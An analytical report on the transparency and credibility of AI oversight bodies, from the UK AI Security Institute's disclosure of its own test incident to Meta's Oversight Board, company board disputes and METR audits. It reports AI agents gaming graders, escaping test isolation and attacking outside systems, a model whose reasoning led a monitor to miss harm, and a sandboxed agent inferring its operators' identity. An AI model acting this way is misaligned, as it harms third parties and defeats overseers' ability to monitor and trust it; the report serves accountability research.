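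The responsible minister told Parliament about the incident on 7 September. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) listed recent incidents reported by "OpenAI, Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute itself". This put the institute's failure on the parliamentary record, which a government embarrassed by its own directorate might have preferred to avoid. But the minister placed the failure among several similar ones at AI companies and emphasised that the agents had acted in ways their operators hadn't anticipated. The statement is the government's account of its own institute, so it is weak evidence of what MPs thought.

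OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how outsiders test its models. According to Paubox, the review would cover how the company assesses requests for internet access and when a test has to stop. This seems a sensible precaution, but it shows that an institute that admits to using its access carelessly may get less of it.

Some people distrust disclosures like this. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported incidents involving their own models only days before, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether those reports were a stunt to show how powerful the models were. That suspicion applies less to the institute, which has no model to sell, but a cynic could still argue that a frightening incident makes a testing institute look more necessary.

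### A model's failure and the institute's own

The institute normally publishes other organisations' failures. On 21 July, a week before the alert, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A post like this mostly embarrasses the companies that made the models, and it reflects well on the institute because its staff caught the cheating.

When the institute reports its own mistake, readers learn that its precautions were poor, and the institute bears the embarrassment. Publishing dozens of critical findings about models is therefore weak evidence that an oversight body would be equally frank about itself.

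The two disclosures also look worse together than separately. By 21 July the institute had told the public that models cheated in its cyber tests. On 25 July agents in one of those tests began to act against real people through an internet connection that nobody was monitoring for this purpose. The institute had published a warning that it didn't act on in time. Readers can see this only by comparing the two posts, so the institute's openness made its failure easier to criticise.

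The institute had published weaknesses in its systems before, but under more comfortable conditions. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures. Staff had set up that experiment to look for leaks, so finding one meant the experiment had worked.

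After the incident, the institute used what it had learned to test other models. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Applying the lessons to other models is probably the most useful response to a failure, although it also turned attention back to a company's product.

Even the institute's reports on models leave a lot out. When Anthropic decided that the first Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States that could examine it, according to the think tank CEPA, and it published an evaluation within a week. But Raconteur, a business magazine, counted only two detailed evaluations when the institute had tested 22 models without naming them. It had made 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to do illicit tasks,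 and found every model vulnerable. A company choosing a chatbot couldn't tell from these results which one to avoid. Anonymity presumably makes developers more willing to give the institute the cooperation it needs.

The stated goal of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is to promote "a shared understanding of where AI capabilities are today". That goal concerns openness about AI, and an institute could pursue it well while disclosing almost nothing about how it makes its own decisions.

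### The developers decide what it can test

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that ending the institute's dependence on developers' goodwill would take legislation. The institute doesn't seem to be asking for much more authority over developers. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for them.

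A month after the incident report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only American organisations had been able to vet the model. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations for now, and that it was working with the US government to expand access as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither statement explains why the institute didn't get the model.

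American policy is a more likely explanation for this than the incident, although Anthropic's model had just misbehaved while the institute was testing it. The Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of the model over the summer, then restored access. OpenAI's model had also misbehaved in the July test, yet OpenAI let the institute test Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

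Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days but can no longer count on that access. They want the institute to rely less on early access, for instance by helping to set requirements for British firms that evaluate AI for the government.

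The public learned of both episodes from journalists. To judge by the titles on its blog up to 26 October, the institute published nothing about Mythos 5.1 or the request from the White House. This gap in its openness is arguably more important than anything missing from the incident report. People who see no warning about a new model might assume that the institute tested it and found nothing alarming, when it never saw the model. Still, the institute may have been wise to avoid a public argument with the companies and the government on which its access depended.

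The institute could largely fix this by keeping a public list of major new models that notes whether it tested each one before release. The list wouldn't reveal dangerous or commercially sensitive test results. But companies might dislike having their models listed as untested, and an institute that depends on their goodwill has a reason not to displease them.

### What probably happened to public trust

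Nobody appears to have measured how the incident affected public trust in the institute. Its list of publications includes no survey on the question, and there seems to be no earlier poll of trust in it to use as a baseline. The effect can only be predicted from other evidence, and the predictions don't all agree.

The experiments on self-disclosure suggest that the institute lost less trust than it would have if Reuters had revealed its role first, especially because it explained how it had found the problem. Readers probably came to see it as more honest but less competent.

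However, this benefit depends on people knowing who disclosed the failure. Readers of the institute's 4 August post saw it admit the failure itself, but some people who saw only the headline about a student outing a government attack probably reacted as if the institute had been caught.

Research on scientists who criticise their own work suggests that the changes announced in October should matter more than the admission in August. But a story about improved network controls is much less exciting than one about an AI that invents people, so I doubt many people who heard about the failure also heard about the changes.

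The institute lacked the kind of public loyalty that helps protect the US Supreme Court's reputation, so people who first heard of it through this incident may have formed a poor opinion of it. There were probably too few of them to change the national average much. Most Britons in YouGov's August poll blamed the company behind an AI system for incidents like these, but that view may protect the institute less in this case because the institute itself had switched off the safety filters and opened the internet connection.

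Organisations that work with the institute directly seem to have kept some confidence in it. OpenAI gave it a new model within about a month of the disclosure, and the government gave it a key role in developing technical standards for the most capable AI. But companies and ministers have their own reasons to work with the institute, so their behaviour does not show whether citizens would accept its verdict on a model they thought was dangerous.

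Researchers could still use the real documents to test whether owning up to the incident helped the institute, though it is too late to measure how opinion changed in August. One group would read the institute's August post, a second the same facts written as a newspaper exposé, a third the August post together with the October changes, and a fourth only a description of the institute. Everyone would rate the institute's honesty and competence separately, and say whether they would accept its judgment on the next model.

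## Company review boards: disagreement published and disagreement leaked

Readers of the AI Security Institute's incident report couldn't tell whether any staff had objected to the open internet connection. Company review boards usually don't disclose whether anyone objected, either. The main exception is Meta's Oversight Board, which regularly publishes its members' disagreements. The public has learned of disputes at Google, Axon and OpenAI through petitions, resignations and dismissals.

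### How Meta's Oversight Board works

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to allow or remove posts on platforms including Facebook and Instagram. It judges posts rather than AI models, although some of the posts are AI-generated. It is probably the most court-like of the boards that technology companies have set up.

Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can appeal to the Oversight Board. It can't hear every appeal, so it prioritizes cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to the Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026). It then invites public comments. A five-member panel decides the case, and a majority of the full Board has to approve the decision.

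The Board publishes its reasons, and Meta must carry out its ruling on the post. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* reports that Meta doesn't have to adopt these recommendations but must respond within 60 days, and that the Board ultimately depends on Meta for its money.

### A split decision about a deepfake

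In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video of a Labour councillor in Scotland appearing to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The video seems to have been made with AI. The councillor and another person reported it, but no human at Meta reviewed it. After the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules and didn't need an AI label, partly because few people had engaged with it and Meta considered it satirical.

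The Board selected the case on 21 May 2026. Tell MAMA, a British group that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, and a Ukrainian civil society organisation were among those that sent comments, which appear in the Oversight Board's *Portal de comentários públicos* (2026). On 17 September, 17 weeks after selecting the case, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. Its members disagreed on two questions, as the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) explains:

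| Question | Majority | Minority views |
|---|---|---|
| Was the video hate speech? | Yes, because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes | No, because its target was the politician's supposed views, and political speech deserves more protection |
| If it hadn't been hate speech, how should Meta have treated it as misinformation? | Leave it up with a "High Risk AI" label | One minority preferred a milder "AI Info" label, while another would have removed the video |

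A reader of the Board's decisions can follow each side's argument but can't tell which members took which side or how many did, so a "minority" could be a single person. The court experiments mostly gave participants the vote count, so their results may not apply to the Board.

Leaving out the names prevents journalists from sorting the members into political camps, as they do with US Supreme Court justices, and lets a member oppose a popular ruling without becoming a target for abuse. It may also make members more willing to disagree, since publicity seems to have reduced spoken dissent at the Federal Reserve. But outsiders can't check whether the same few members always side with Meta, which would be useful to know because Meta funds the board.

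### What outsiders do with a minority opinion

In April 2025 the Oversight Board issued another split ruling, *Gender Identity Debate Videos*. The majority upheld Meta's decisions to leave up two videos, one of a transgender woman being confronted for using a women's bathroom and the other of a transgender athlete winning a race.

GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, had told the Board that the posts broke Meta's rules on bullying. It criticised the ruling and emphasised that a minority of the Board had agreed with GLAAD. According to the theory of procedural justice, publishing the minority opinion should have made the ruling easier to accept, but GLAAD used it as evidence that the majority was wrong. Ordinary users who disliked the ruling may have reacted differently, since they don't campaign for a living as advocacy groups do.

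A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observed that "a significant minority" of the Board apparently wanted to remove the videos, and that the minority's view took up nearly as much space as the majority's. Without a vote count, readers have little evidence of the minority's size except the length of its opinion, which is a poor guide.

The Oversight Board wrote in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that its split opinions show how complex the issues are and "the reasonable differences that thoughtful deliberation and debate can generate". Bentsen gave a similar explanation for why dissent raised acceptance of the Norwegian asylum ruling. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers of the Board's decisions see its disagreements this way.

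### Experiments on who should decide

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people prefer an expert panel to other ways of moderating posts. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts on divisive subjects such as vaccines and electoral fraud. Each participant saw four posts and read that Facebook had either removed them or left them up, an outcome the researchers varied randomly. One decision was attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users.

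Participants then answered five questions, including whether the decision-maker was fair and whether it should have authority over such decisions. The combined score had a possible range of 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. They also scored a point higher than contractors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Agreement with the outcome mattered about four times as much as the largest of these differences. People who most strongly agreed with a decision gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who most strongly disagreed. There was no sign that disagreement lowered an expert panel's score less than it lowered the scores of the alternatives. People who disliked a decision scored the panel somewhat higher than an algorithm, but so did people who liked it. The panel's legitimacy was modest in that it apparently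 didn't soften the effect of disagreement, though a study of 93 people could have missed a small softening effect.

When participants explained their choices, half of those who found expert panels the most trustworthy mentioned the experts' training and knowledge, and about a quarter thought that having several people would reduce bias. Only 8 percent of those who considered expert panels the most impartial gave independence from Facebook as a reason. This is a little surprising, since companies and their critics argue so much about boards' independence. But the descriptions participants read were short, and they might have cared more about independence if they had read that the company appointed and paid the experts.

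Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment for *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. They asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a panel's decision about whether posts were harmfully misleading, and to rate the panel's legitimacy. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published estimates. Each panel of experts or laypeople had three members who didn't discuss the posts, and the laypeople had no special qualifications.

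| Decision-maker | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced laypeople | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative laypeople | 3.45 |
| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The head of the company did no better than a coin flip. A company could therefore gain a lot by giving decisions to outside experts, at least among people who believe the experts are really in charge.

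Legitimacy rose by 0.16 points when participants read that the subject experts discussed the posts with each other. This is some evidence that people like to know that a panel debates its decisions, but replacing the company's head with experts had more than eight times the effect. Participants learned only that a discussion took place, which is closer to reading a published procedure than a transcript.

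Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, though they still preferred experts to a small panel of ordinary people. But lay panels of 30 people who had passed a knowledge test and discussed the posts did about as well overall as subject experts who didn't discuss them. Among Republicans, the best lay panels did better than the best expert panels. An AI company that wants acceptance across parties might therefore consider adding members of the public to its board, although laypeople would find it harder to judge a test of a model's hacking ability than a misleading post.

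### Would publishing disagreement help a company board?

The most direct evidence on this question comes from a survey experiment that Gallup ran for the Knight Foundation in March 2020, before Facebook's board had decided any cases. *Free Expression, Harmful Speech and Censorship in a Digital World* (2020) reports that 1,449 American adults saw pairs of imaginary boards and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The boards differed in who appointed the members, how diverse the members were, how much power the board had and what it published. Respondents also said how each board would affect their trust in the company that adopted it.

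Respondents rated the effect on their trust from 1 (would fall a lot) to 5 (would rise a lot), with 3 meaning no change. A brief summary of decisions raised the average rating by 0.25 points compared with no explanation. A detailed report that included "areas where members disagreed" raised it by 0.43 points among people who used social media daily and 0.32 points among people who didn't.

Openness about disagreement therefore doesn't seem to put people off, at least as an idea. But the experiment didn't test disagreement separately from detail. The full report scored only about 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than the brief summary, and the extra detail could account for all of that. Respondents were also predicting their reactions to a board that promised such reports, and someone who welcomes the promise could still be annoyed by an actual minority opinion.

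Publication also can't make up for a board's other weaknesses. A board that the company appointed, with no effort at diversity, only advisory powers and no public explanations, scored 2.46, meaning it would reduce trust in the company. If the effects simply add up, publishing detailed reports would raise that score to between 2.8 and 2.9, still slightly worse than no change. The best combination, which included independent appointment and a diverse membership, scored 3.65.

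Whether the company had to obey the board accounted for only 9 percent of the importance respondents gave to the four features, compared with 33 percent for transparency. They may have assumed that any board would have some influence. A person who learns that a company has ignored its board might care more about the board's power.

In the same survey, 81 percent thought that content oversight boards were a good or very good idea. The share who wanted independent boards to decide what people can post rose from 46 to 65 percent after respondents answered a series of questions about them. Respondents had considered only the idea of a board and not its record, so the rise doesn't show that people come to like an institution as they learn about it. Daphne Keller, a platform regulation expert at Stanford, said in the report that people might be disappointed by a board "handling just a few cases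 at a time". There seems to be no later national survey showing whether they were.

### The Oversight Board's current standing

The Board still criticises Meta. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 the Board's co-chairs complained about election-related mistakes, including removing accounts linked to the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States and restricting accounts associated with Brazil's President Lula. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches.

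The Oversight Board has less influence over Meta's rules than over individual posts. In March 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on a video about an armed conflict, and asked for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. According to a news report on the web portal GMX, Meta responded that it would follow the recommendations for "identical" content posted "in the same context". Few videos would meet that condition. Six months later, the Board made nine more recommendations in its rulings on the councillor and a similar video of a Muslim campaigner (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

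The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2024) writes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the Board has gained meaningful independence, revealed how Meta's otherwise opaque processes work and brought about reforms. But her title warns against assuming that these achievements amount to legitimacy. They are stronger evidence that the Board deserves some trust than that the public accepts its authority.

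### Google, Axon and OpenAI

Google announced an external council on the ethics of AI on 26 March 2019. Its eight members planned to meet four times that year and publish a summary of their discussions. More than 2,000 employees signed a public petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council.

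Google had disclosed only the council's membership and mandate, which was enough to start a dispute. The council had not yet met, so the public learned why some employees objected but nothing about how it would have judged Google's technology. The case is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a board publishes its reasoning. It does suggest that a company should expect an argument about who sits on its board, and would do better to have that argument before announcing the names.

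The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, was more productive. In 2019 it published a report advising against facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed not to use it. The board and the company later disagreed over drones, and Axon went against the board's advice.

In spring 2022, Axon's review board voted eight to four against even a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much more ambitious plan to put such drones in schools. The board objected publicly. Axon paused the project within days, but nine board members still resigned and published a statement explaining why. The public learned from them about the vote and that the company had gone ahead against their advice. Axon later set up a different advisory council.

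The eight-to-four vote was an ordinary disagreement among the members. The board broke up because members discovered that Axon could ignore it on something the majority considered dangerous. The four members who lost the vote had no need to resign over it, because they had been able to make their case. Publicity may also have stopped the plan when the vote couldn't, since Axon backed down only after an outcry.

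OpenAI's dispute involved its board of directors, which had the power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and giving no examples. Over the next few days journalists published rival theories, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

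The public got a fuller account only in 2024. In March, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's investigation, but not the full report. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, said in a podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

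A better explanation might have persuaded some employees, and the experiments on public bodies suggest that a decision seems less fair when no reasons are given. But employees also had a lot of money at stake in a planned share sale, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The directors may also have had legal reasons to keep quiet. The case shows that a formally powerful board can lose a dispute after barely explaining its decision, but not how much the lack of explanation contributed.

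### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to three bodies at the company: the Mission Advisory Council, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee.

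OpenAI responded the next day. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both accounts. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It did not say what the information was or who had received it. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

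Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, and had given him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Balesni's work was about preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and involved other companies. The researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

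These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak and OpenAI both describe a dispute about communication, and an employee could break a rule on confidential information while sincerely trying to make AI safer. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not published the messages, the policy or the findings of the investigation, all of which would be needed to settle this. Only Korbak has given the METR explanation, so it may not apply to the other two.

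The three also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. If employees do become more cautious with outside evaluators, the evaluators may miss important information even if they publish everything they learn. The public will then have less reason to trust their reports, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers.

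OpenAI defended itself publicly eight days after the newspaper story and a day after the letter. Research on self-disclosure suggests that this timing put the company at a disadvantage, because a newspaper and the people OpenAI had dismissed had already described the events. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss dismissals, but a safety committee has more freedom to comment on whether employees can still raise concerns. The Associated Press story includes no response from any of the three bodies that received the letter.

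### Employees' fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use only.

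OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

"Many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the safety staff. A reader also can't tell whether the employees had seen the test results themselves, or whether either company's safety board agreed with them. Meta's Oversight Board doesn't say how many members were in the minority either, but it does publish the minority's argument and the decision they opposed. Here there was no decision to read, because the companies had not released the models.

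The report still gave the public information it could hardly have got from the companies' usual publications, which mostly describe models nearing release. If the most serious disagreements concern models that stay inside a company, a board that publishes its reasons only at release won't disclose them.

### Disagreement inside a decision and disagreement through exit

A minority opinion and a resignation letter can contain the same objection, but readers may draw different conclusions about the institution from each. Some members of Meta's Board objected to the deepfake ruling and lost the argument, but the decision included their reasons and the Board moved on to its next case. A reader could reasonably conclude that the Board tolerates dissent. The nine members who left Axon's board were saying that the company no longer listened. A dismissal is harder to interpret because the company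 may be punishing dissent or the employee may have broken a rule.

The public also gets a skewed picture of board disagreements when members resign. Those who leave usually tell only their side, and those who stay may be unable to reply. Some disagreements never become public because the unhappy members stay or leave quietly under confidentiality agreements. The well-known cases therefore make boards look more prone to conflict than they probably are.

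In the experiments, Americans considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or the head of a company, and they liked the idea of panels that discuss their decisions and report disagreement. But agreement with the outcome mattered more than who decided, at least in the small study that compared them. All of this research concerns content moderation, so it may not apply to boards that judge dangerous AI models.

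The belief that leaks and resignations damage a board's legitimacy rests on case histories. Nobody seems to have measured public support for Google's council, Axon's board or OpenAI's directors before and after their disputes. It is also unclear whether publicity destroyed any of the three. Google gave in to objections about a member, Axon's members left because the company had overridden them, and OpenAI's directors lost to a chief executive whom almost all the staff supported. People probably think less of a board whose members resign than of one that reports a split vote, but no experiment has compared the two.

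Researchers could fairly easily run an experiment to test this. All participants would read that a company's safety board had cleared a model by four votes to three. One group would read the minority's objections in the board's own report, a second would read the same objections in a resignation letter, and a third in a letter from members the company had dismissed. If acceptance fell only in the last two groups, people would be reacting to how the disagreement became public rather than to the disagreement itself.

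### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI has publicly named the members of its Safety and Security Committee and described the committee's powers. Delaware's attorney general allowed the company to restructure in October 2025 on the condition that the committee could stop the release of a model. The committee published general recommendations in September 2024, but no votes, minutes or dissents seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever used its power to delay a model.

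OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company staff, has a larger public record. It reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and advises the company's leaders on whether safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's system cards often report the group's conclusion about a model, but not whether its members agreed. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the leaders can reject the group's advice or decide without it. A reader who sees only the final decision can't tell when this has happened.

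Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The company publishes the trustees' names, the Trust's purpose and announcements of new appointments. The trustees don't normally decide on individual models. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, then share their decision with the directors and trustees. No objection by a trustee appears to have become public.

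Anthropic has come closer to publishing a minority opinion by releasing criticism from its staff. In October 2025 it published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, together with a review by an internal team assigned to find weaknesses in the report's argument. Readers could compare the company's case with these criticisms without anyone having to resign to make them public.

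Both companies could report disagreement much as Meta's Board already does. A safety committee could disclose that a minority had opposed a release and summarise its reasons, without naming anyone or including details that would help an attacker. It could also state how often it had delayed a model, which would reveal no dangerous information.

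## Published model audits and incident reports

If a company's safety committee reported its disagreements, readers would have to trust the company's account of them. An outside auditor can provide a second account. In 2026 METR published assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies published investigations of their own failures. How far readers should trust these documents depends partly on arrangements that few readers notice, such as who chose the questions and who could delete text.

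### Who controls an audit

An AI company usually picks its own auditor, so it can avoid a strict one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. Payment creates a similar problem, which METR avoids by not charging for assessments like these. But a company that dislikes METR's findings can still decide not to invite it back.

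Access and editing rights vary a lot, even when the auditor is the same. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written about itself. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and wrote a summary that Anthropic could edit. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The table compares these three with METR's investigation of an OpenAI incident.

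| Subject | What METR could use | What the company could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | The report alone | Veto publication or redact | No redactions, some minor changes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model, plus some information from Anthropic | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| AI's role in Anthropic's research | Much more internal information | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
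| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 records of agents' work, their messages, and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information | OpenAI redacted some details, which METR mostly described in general terms |

A company's veto over publication can mislead the public even if every published review is accurate. Suppose an auditor writes ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and the company blocks three of those four. Readers then see six favourable reviews out of seven, or 86 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent.

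Anthropic has allowed at least one unfavourable review to be published. In May 2026, METR published its view that an Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI models automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR also published an updated review, listed the differences between the two versions, and expected Anthropic to revise its report. Readers could see both the criticism and its effect, which is rare.

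In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. This is a good rule, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything.

### Levels of assurance and safety-washing

Safety-washing means making safety claims for show. A company could do it with a real audit, by advertising that outsiders had examined its model and leaving out that they had two days and read only what the company gave them.

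The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would make this harder, because each audit would come with a statement of how much confidence it justifies. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at that level would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation rather than one model. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. By these standards, a review of a company's own risk report belongs near the bottom, while employee-like access is a step towards the second level.

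They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 shows why. It contained observations from 23 September but appeared on 9 November, after METR had published a better-informed assessment of Anthropic's research. METR pointed readers to that assessment, but someone who saw only a line in a news story about a "predeployment evaluation" wouldn't have known that the summary was partly out of date.

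To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They base it on the American body that oversees the auditors of companies' accounts. Without a similar body for AI, the public has to judge auditors mainly by reputation.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

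Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had behaved during the hacking test that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program they thought would grade them.

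METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add about whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious the security breach was or whether OpenAI was fixing the problem properly. METR therefore gives readers only part of the answer to whether OpenAI had been negligent.

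OpenAI also supplied the evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected. They noted in their drafts that this evidence had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and provided about 1,000 more transcripts. According to Redwood Research, which published the same report, the investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the message board. OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted couldn't have established how complete the evidence was, because most transcripts seemed to be missing a little activity.

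A stranger weakness is that AI did much of the reading. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They didn't notice it lying, but couldn't rule that out.

The investigators admitted in a footnote that, while drafting and negotiating redactions, they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. They stood by their conclusions. An auditor can evidently refuse a company's money and still feel pressure to stay on good terms with it. Most auditors probably feel the same pressure without mentioning it, so it would be unfair to trust METR less than an auditor who kept quiet. But a reader who had assumed METR was under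 no pressure should trust it a little less.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic said that the account reflected its understanding at the time and that it would update the account if details changed.

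Six weeks later, Anthropic corrected that account in three ways.

A fourth incident had occurred in January 2026. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff came across the relevant files in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The prospect of an outside audit had therefore improved the company's own disclosure before METR published anything about these incidents.

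Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently believed everything was a simulation. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that real systems installed. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

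Anthropic also reported that its testing before release hadn't shown that the models could behave this badly, and that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, which Anthropic called concerning.

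Some of the assessment is more favourable to the company. Anthropic stressed that the models hadn't concealed anything or pursued goals of their own, and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. These judgments may be right, but they are where an outside opinion would be most useful. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and its employees may share confidential information.

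### Independence and candour in the two reports

Anthropic was judging its own product, while METR had no model to defend, so Anthropic's report was less independent. But it was in some ways better informed, because Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts and experiment on the models. METR couldn't even query the OpenAI model that had done most of the damage.

METR and Anthropic were candid about different things. METR was frank about the weaknesses of its investigation but had agreed not to assess OpenAI's precautions. Anthropic criticised its own precautions and its earlier statement, and released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its interpretation. It also admitted that a monitor had failed in a replay, though no outsider had forced it to. Like the UK AI Security Institute's admission of its own mistakes in August, that admission is good evidence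 of honesty.

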